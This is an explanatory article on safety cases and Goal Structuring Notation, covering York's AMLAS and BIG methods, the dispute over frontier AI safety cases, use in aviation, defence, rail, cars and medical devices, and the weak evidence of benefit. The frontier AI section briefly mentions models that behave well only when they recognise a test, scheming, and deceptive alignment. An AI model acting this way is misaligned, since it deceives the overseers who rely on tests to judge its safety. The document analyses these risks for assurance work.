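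York's main guidance on machine learning components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from 2021. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which in outline require engineers to produce the following:

| AMLAS stage | What the engineers produce |
|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | The safety requirements for the model, linked to the hazards it could contribute to |
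| Safety requirements | The same requirements in technical terms, such as thresholds for performance and robustness |
| Data management | Requirements for the data, and data sets that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Model learning | A trained model, with reasons for the choices behind it |
| Model verification | Evidence that the model meets its safety requirements |
| Model deployment | Evidence that it does so within the wider system, including through monitoring and updates |

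Each of the six stages has its own GSN argument pattern. Together, these patterns support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements in a defined environment.

AMLAS takes those requirements from the wider system, and a second method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), is meant to supply them. Its GSN pattern begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then divides into separate arguments for operation inside and outside the conditions the system was built for. The engineers identify hazardous scenarios and derive requirements from them level by level, much as in the software catalogue. At an ACP, they must give reasons to believe that the list of scenarios is complete.

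Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite whose neural network looks for wildfires. There are four requirements:

- locate a fire to within 200 metres
- inform the emergency services within three hours of its start
- identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area
- raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month

No neural network can meet the three-hour limit alone, because the satellite first has to pass over the fire. The 95% target counts only fires that the instrument captures, so a fire hidden from the instrument would not count as a failure, even though nobody would send firefighters to it.

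### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, all at York, combined these methods in March 2025. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the argument weighs safety against other values, connects technical claims to social ones, and relies on established safety practice. It consists of GSN modules in layers:

- **Ethics.** PRAISE, a set of patterns for arguing that a use of AI is ethically acceptable, starts from four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect human autonomy and be just. The module on justice sits at the top and deals with trade-offs.
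- **System.** SACE covers the whole system and the people who use it.
- **Purpose-specific model.** AMLAS covers a model trained for one task.
- **General-purpose model.** A further module covers models whose developers had no particular final system in mind, such as large language models. A purpose-specific model built on one can link to it.

Their example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how a concern at one of these layers affects the layers below. Under the ethics patterns, the hospital would have to argue that the patients who bear the risk also share the benefit, and that doctors remain free to overrule the software.

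At the system level, one hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A sharp cut can make the pressure collapse, and a sharp increase can disturb the heartbeat. The researchers defined a large change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. In 2,160 past dose decisions, doctors made such a change 60 times (3%), while the model recommended one 756 times (35%).

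At the model level, the researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to the function that training tries to minimise:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the change in dose, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5 and λ for a change of 1.75. After retraining, the model recommended a large change 170 times (8%).

This is a big improvement on one hazard, and a reviewer can trace it from the patient to a line of mathematics. But the new rate is still nearly three times the doctors' rate. Some large changes may be medically right, and the totals don't show whether the model now makes them for the same patients as the doctors did. The totals also don't measure whether patients would recover. Habli and colleagues credit AMLAS with guiding the change, but they didn't compare their results with those of engineers who knew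 of the hazard and worked without AMLAS.

The software was trained for a single purpose, so it does not need the general-purpose module. A hospital that built a similar tool on a large language model would need that module.

The BIG argument is a template, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools would. His method has safety case authors look for ways the system may be unsafe, to counter their tendency to notice only evidence that it is safe.

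### The dispute over frontier AI

Other researchers had begun to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, and Marie Buhl and colleagues published *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a paper on open problems in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

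At first the York researchers built on this work. The general-purpose module in the BIG argument is Clymer's structure redrawn in GSN. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

A year later Habli was much more critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that Clymer and Buhl justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but leave out much of what those industries do. A conventional safety case begins early in development and continues until the system is scrapped. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their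 development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had anticipated some of their objections. As the critics acknowledge, Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment and noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed safety cases that cover a system's whole life, and wrote that there was still "little clarity" about what these would look like. Hilton and colleagues included steps in development, and listed the choice of hazards, notation and top claim among their open problems.

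General-purpose models also have no single setting, so their developer can't list the hazards of every hospital, bank and car in which someone may install one. The developer can still examine whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, which is a danger wherever the model runs. Habli and colleagues had accepted this in the BIG argument. They wanted developers to rule out such capabilities first, and then to assess safety in a particular setting as soon as someone chose one.

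Much of the disagreement is about how much a model's development can reveal about its behaviour. Engineers can calculate the effect of thickening a turbine blade, but developers are much less able to predict the effect of a change in training, which is a good reason to rely on tests of the finished model. But a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Its training history could then be important evidence, so Feakins and colleagues have good reason to ask for both kinds of evidence.

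Some of their other objections are weaker. They fault one template for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument in between. Kelly's method allows this once a claim is specific enough, and their own example does it too. But the template's claim, that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack", is far too broad to support this way. They also object that Hilton and colleagues would split off a separate safety case for the first phase of training. Kelly's modules exist to allow such splits, provided somebody records how the parts depend on each other.

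Their criticism of the hazard analysis is more persuasive. Clymer and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected losses reach that threshold, and who decides. They recommend the usual order of work, which is to identify hazards, remove those you can, reduce the risk from the rest, and have a named person accept what remains. They cite a method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Someone would still have to accept the remaining risk, since a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 cases in a million tasks like those tested.

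For risks to human survival, they suggest the ALARP principle, under which a developer can stop reducing a risk when further measures would cost far more than they are worth. But they also say that the severity of such a disaster would appear to be infinite, in which case no finite cost would be too high and the developer could never stop.

Feakins and colleagues end with their own GSN argument. Its top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", whereas Kelly would have asked only that it be "acceptably safe". The argument covers two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they include controls for development, deployment and the period after release, which fills the gap they found in other people's work. The evidence comes from a dozen published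 works rather than one model's records, so the example illustrates a structure but doesn't establish that any system is safe.

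## Use in five industries and the evidence that it helps

Feakins and colleagues judged safety cases for frontier AI against the practice of older industries. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* that in Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can enter service. This requirement does not by itself oblige anyone to draw the safety case in GSN.

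The University of York's 2014 submission, an account of its own success, lists rules and handbooks that mention GSN, which is easy to confuse with requiring it. The documents it lists for the five industries below recommend GSN, cite work on it or leave the choice of notation open, with one doubtful exception in air traffic control. Engineers can still use GSN widely without being required to, and in 2025 Hawkins described it as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments.

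### Aviation

The doubtful exception is EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. York says EUROCONTROL requires a GSN argument in any safety case report, and cites edition 2.2 of the organisation's manual, from November 2006.

Edition 2.1 of EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) came out a month earlier and is much milder. It describes GSN as a recognised notation "considered to be good practice", and its advice draws on such practice "without prescribing a particular methodology". EUROCONTROL had already included the final comments from outside users in that edition, so it would be surprising if a recommendation had become a requirement a month later.

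European safety rules at the time did not explicitly require air traffic service providers to produce a safety case. EUROCONTROL chose to use safety cases for its own programmes because it had found them effective.

GSN still takes up much of the manual, including a chapter of examples. The main one is about a hypothetical change to an air traffic service. The top goal, that the change will be acceptably safe in operation, has four goals below it:

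- The concept is safe in principle.
- The engineers have implemented it safely.
- The switch from the old arrangement to the new one will be safe.
- Monitoring will show that the service stays safe afterwards.

EUROCONTROL adapted the notation, calling goals "arguments" and using a separate symbol for safety criteria. In the example, the risk of an accident must either meet a fixed target or be no greater than it is now, and engineers must also reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. An attached assumption states that the present service is safe. The comparison with present risk depends heavily on this assumption, because a risk no greater than today's may still be too high if the present service is dangerous.

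In slides from 2023, EUROCONTROL still listed version 2.2 of the manual as part of its safety case method for free route airspace, where aircraft need not follow fixed routes. In the United States, NASA has used GSN for unmanned aircraft.

### Defence

York reports that 75% of all British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. The figure comes from Adelard, which sells the ASCE tool and counts defence as ASCE's biggest market. York doesn't explain how Adelard arrived at it. The figure suggests that GSN was common in British military aviation around 2013, but it doesn't measure today's use or the quality of the safety cases.

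The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* leaves the choice of method to project teams. The ministry advises them that GSN is not the only method, and that safety cases using other approaches "should not necessarily be regarded as improper or inferior". Kelly's influence is clear in the reading list, which includes his six-step method and two papers he co-wrote, one with an engineer at Westland Helicopters.

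The ministry recommends starting the diagram early in a project, when many claims rest on assumptions, and replacing the assumptions with evidence as results come in. The diagram therefore also shows what work remains. The ministry has extended the use of GSN to arguments that equipment meets environmental requirements. SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a guide to reliability and maintainability, has a chapter on GSN and recommends it for any claim that depends on evidence and argument.

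The ministry also warns that GSN "might give an unrealistic impression of rigour if poorly applied". Reviewers find it easier to check what a diagram contains than to notice what is missing.

Kelly's modules have a less certain record. York reported that for eight years modular GSN had been the technical basis of a ministry-funded programme on certifying military avionics. But Habli and colleagues, also at York, later called the wider adoption of modular safety cases an open question.

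### Railways

York cites an April 2013 handbook for the international rail industry that describes GSN as a "useful technique". The introduction to a later issue, Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (2022), says that none of the content should be treated as prescriptive, because there are other effective ways to do the work. A railway can therefore follow the handbook without using GSN.

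The safety case itself is often compulsory. EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, requires one. Adelard's *Rail Industry*, a 2022 sales leaflet, describes how a large supplier of railway systems asked for help writing these cases with GSN. Adelard built a template in which each branch of the diagram corresponds to a chapter of the safety case, and each node contains instructions for what to write there. ASCE then converts the diagram into a Word document. Adelard promises lower costs but gives no figures.

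The leaflet also describes how independent assessors at the engineering firm Altran use GSN to check safety cases. They set out their own assessments in GSN and ask whether each goal has enough evidence. They did this throughout the upgrades of London Underground's Jubilee and Northern lines between 2002 and 2014, and more recently on the modernisation of four other lines. This is some of the most specific evidence of use in the five industries, although it comes from a company that sells the software.

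New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, tells rail organisations in *How do I structure a safety case?* that the law does not require a safety case to have any particular structure. The agency recommends dividing the document so that readers can follow the reasoning.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires a safety case. According to the University of York, part 10 of the first edition, which ISO replaced in 2018, cites Kelly's thesis and refers to GSN as a suitable technique. Part 10 contains guidelines, so this is a recommendation.

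York also cites a 2013 paper by members of a safety case group at MISRA, a motor industry body that publishes software guidelines. They used GSN for arguments that comply with ISO 26262, and were preparing guidance for car makers that would also use GSN. Ibrahim Habli of York co-wrote the paper, so it was partly York's own work.

Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute behind *GSN with safeTbox*, promotes its GSN tool to car and aerospace companies and urges them to give up informal tools. It also wants to use the goals in a GSN safety case to derive measurements for products in service. Engineers could then compare a goal about unnecessary braking, for example, with data from cars on the road. None of this shows how many car makers use GSN.

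### Medical devices

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked pump makers, in draft guidance, to support their applications with an assurance case. That August, Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported the agency's disappointment with the first cases. The FDA then ran what its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) calls beta testing before it wrote the final guidance.

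The 2014 version of FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* recommends a safety case but is not legally binding. FDA does not prescribe a format, and its terms for the parts of a safety case, "claim", "argument" and "evidence", are closer to Adelard's CAE than to GSN.

If a nurse places a badly designed infusion pump much higher than the point where the needle enters the patient, gravity may push the drug through the tube when the flow should have stopped. The manufacturer could write a GSN goal claiming that its pump prevents this, with a solution below it that cites a test. The FDA would also accept the same claim and test result in a table.

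FDA does cite Kelly's thesis, as York says. Its final guidance refers readers to seven works on assurance cases, and Kelly wrote or co-wrote four of them: the thesis, the procedure for reviewing arguments, the paper on patterns and the paper that separated safety from confidence. FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which it says people often call a "confidence case". In this industry, Kelly's ideas about how to argue seem to have spread more widely than his symbols.

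### Huge charts and cases on the shelf

In the Nimrod Review, his 2009 report on the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave wrote that "GSN provides a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument". York also quotes this, but leaves out his criticism of huge GSN charts that had become ends in themselves.

The two judgements are compatible. GSN helps when a reader can follow the argument from the top claim to the evidence. A chart that covers a wall may contain the same argument, but the engineers' work on it is wasted if nobody can follow it. Tools that generate thousands of nodes make it easier to produce such charts.

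Kelly had published his own warnings in 2008, in an article for SCSC's newsletter called "Are Safety Cases Working?" One was about safety cases that go unused. His method for updating an argument after a change helps only if someone opens the safety case when something changes. He also saw an imbalance between the skills of those who develop safety cases and those who assess them.

A year earlier, he and Habli had argued that people were mistaking the diagram for the safety case. Kelly explained the distinction to students in *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011). The safety case is the whole justification and everything that supports it, such as test reports and design information. A safety case report summarises this material, and a GSN diagram sets out the argument that connects it. If the test report on a fuel valve describes an older model of the valve, the safety case is faulty, and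 improving the diagram won't fix it.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in 2011, which is that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer who has to argue that a valve is safe may collect the tests it passed and stop looking once every goal has a solution below it. If so, safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing, by making people more confident without making the system safer.

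Habli and colleagues take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but they reject as false the criticism that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. Engineers do write some of them late, however. York's list of successes includes a "retrospective" safety case for a cabin on an oil rig, and the FDA asks for a new safety case when a manufacturer modifies an old pump that never had one. The temptation to look only for evidence of safety is probably greatest when a safety case is written late, because the design already exists and changing it would be expensive.

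The usual reply is that someone other than its author should challenge the argument. Kelly's review procedure ends with a search for contrary evidence, and version 3 of the GSN standard has symbols for recording challenges. EUROCONTROL included a similar step in its 2006 checklist of 42 questions, one of which is whether the argument seems immune to counter-arguments that could undermine the top claim. EUROCONTROL also warned engineers not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

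The FDA also compares the claims in safety cases with data on devices already on the market. This is a stronger check because whoever writes the safety case doesn't choose the data. It works less well for a new kind of device, which has no such data.

These replies are sensible, but most of them depend on the reviewer. As Kelly had described, a reviewer may have less expertise than the author. Such a reviewer may approve a weak argument because it looks complete. Even a skilled reviewer may miss a hazard that the author never wrote down.

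### Does it make systems safer?

In its submission, the University of York states that operators and the public ultimately benefit from GSN through safer systems. The supporting sources it lists include standards, tools, a job advertisement and the job titles of people who could vouch for GSN at companies and public bodies, including the FDA and NASA. These sources are good evidence that people use GSN, but York doesn't describe any of them as a comparison of accident rates with and without it.

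Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill looked at the wider question for NASA in 2017. As Habli and colleagues report, they extracted seven claims that people make for assurance cases:

1. They succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better.
4. They organise information more effectively.
5. They meet the challenges of modern certification.
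6. They offer an efficient route to certification.
7. They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The evidence for these claims comes from published literature, little of it systematic empirical work, and from interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Many practitioners are positive about assurance cases, but people who have put years into a method are not the best judges of whether another would have worked better.

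The claims are also hard to test. The first is nearly circular, because a defender can always reply that a failed assurance case was unsuitable for that project. None of the seven is a direct claim that accidents become rarer. All of them are about assurance cases in general, so even good evidence for them would not show that GSN is better than prose or CAE.

In 2020 Mallory Graydon, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, turned such claims into testable hypotheses that one kind of argument gives a certain person more of a certain benefit than an alternative does. For example, one hypothesis could be that a GSN argument helps a regulator find more missing hazards than a prose argument does. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of regulators the same flawed argument in different formats and counting the flaws each group finds.

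Habli and colleagues find Graydon's hypotheses interesting but think they don't fit together into a theory. The hypotheses also leave out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the notation. A better argument may add little for a familiar braking system but a lot for an aircraft that taxis without a pilot.

Habli, Hawkins and a third York researcher conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Habli and Hawkins have spent much of their careers on GSN, so they had little to gain from this conclusion. The three also found very few reports of engineers reusing argument patterns, especially between organisations, although patterns were among Kelly's main additions to GSN. They attribute this mostly to how few people publish their experience, so reuse may be more common than the literature suggests.

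The evidence for safety cases is poor, but they may still be useful, and Habli and colleagues point out that few safety methods have better evidence. Evidence is hard to gather because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results. Safety cases also cost money that some critics would rather spend on developing and following detailed standards for each industry, so a fair test has to compare safety cases with a rival method.

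Habli and colleagues sketch such a test for aircraft software. It compares three ways of justifying that the software is safe:

- a GSN safety case written in ASCE
- a detailed table of hazards showing that every risk is low or tolerable
- the records required by DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, with a summary in ordinary text

Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers better understood how the software could contribute to hazards. They would then count the safety events caused by software over five years of operation. The first step matters because the counts may be inconclusive. If one aircraft had two such events in five years and another had one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

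The study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for it. They suggest that researchers could at least study one method closely while a company uses it on a real project. They distinguish this from an illustrative case study, which can help explain a method but can't show that it would work elsewhere.
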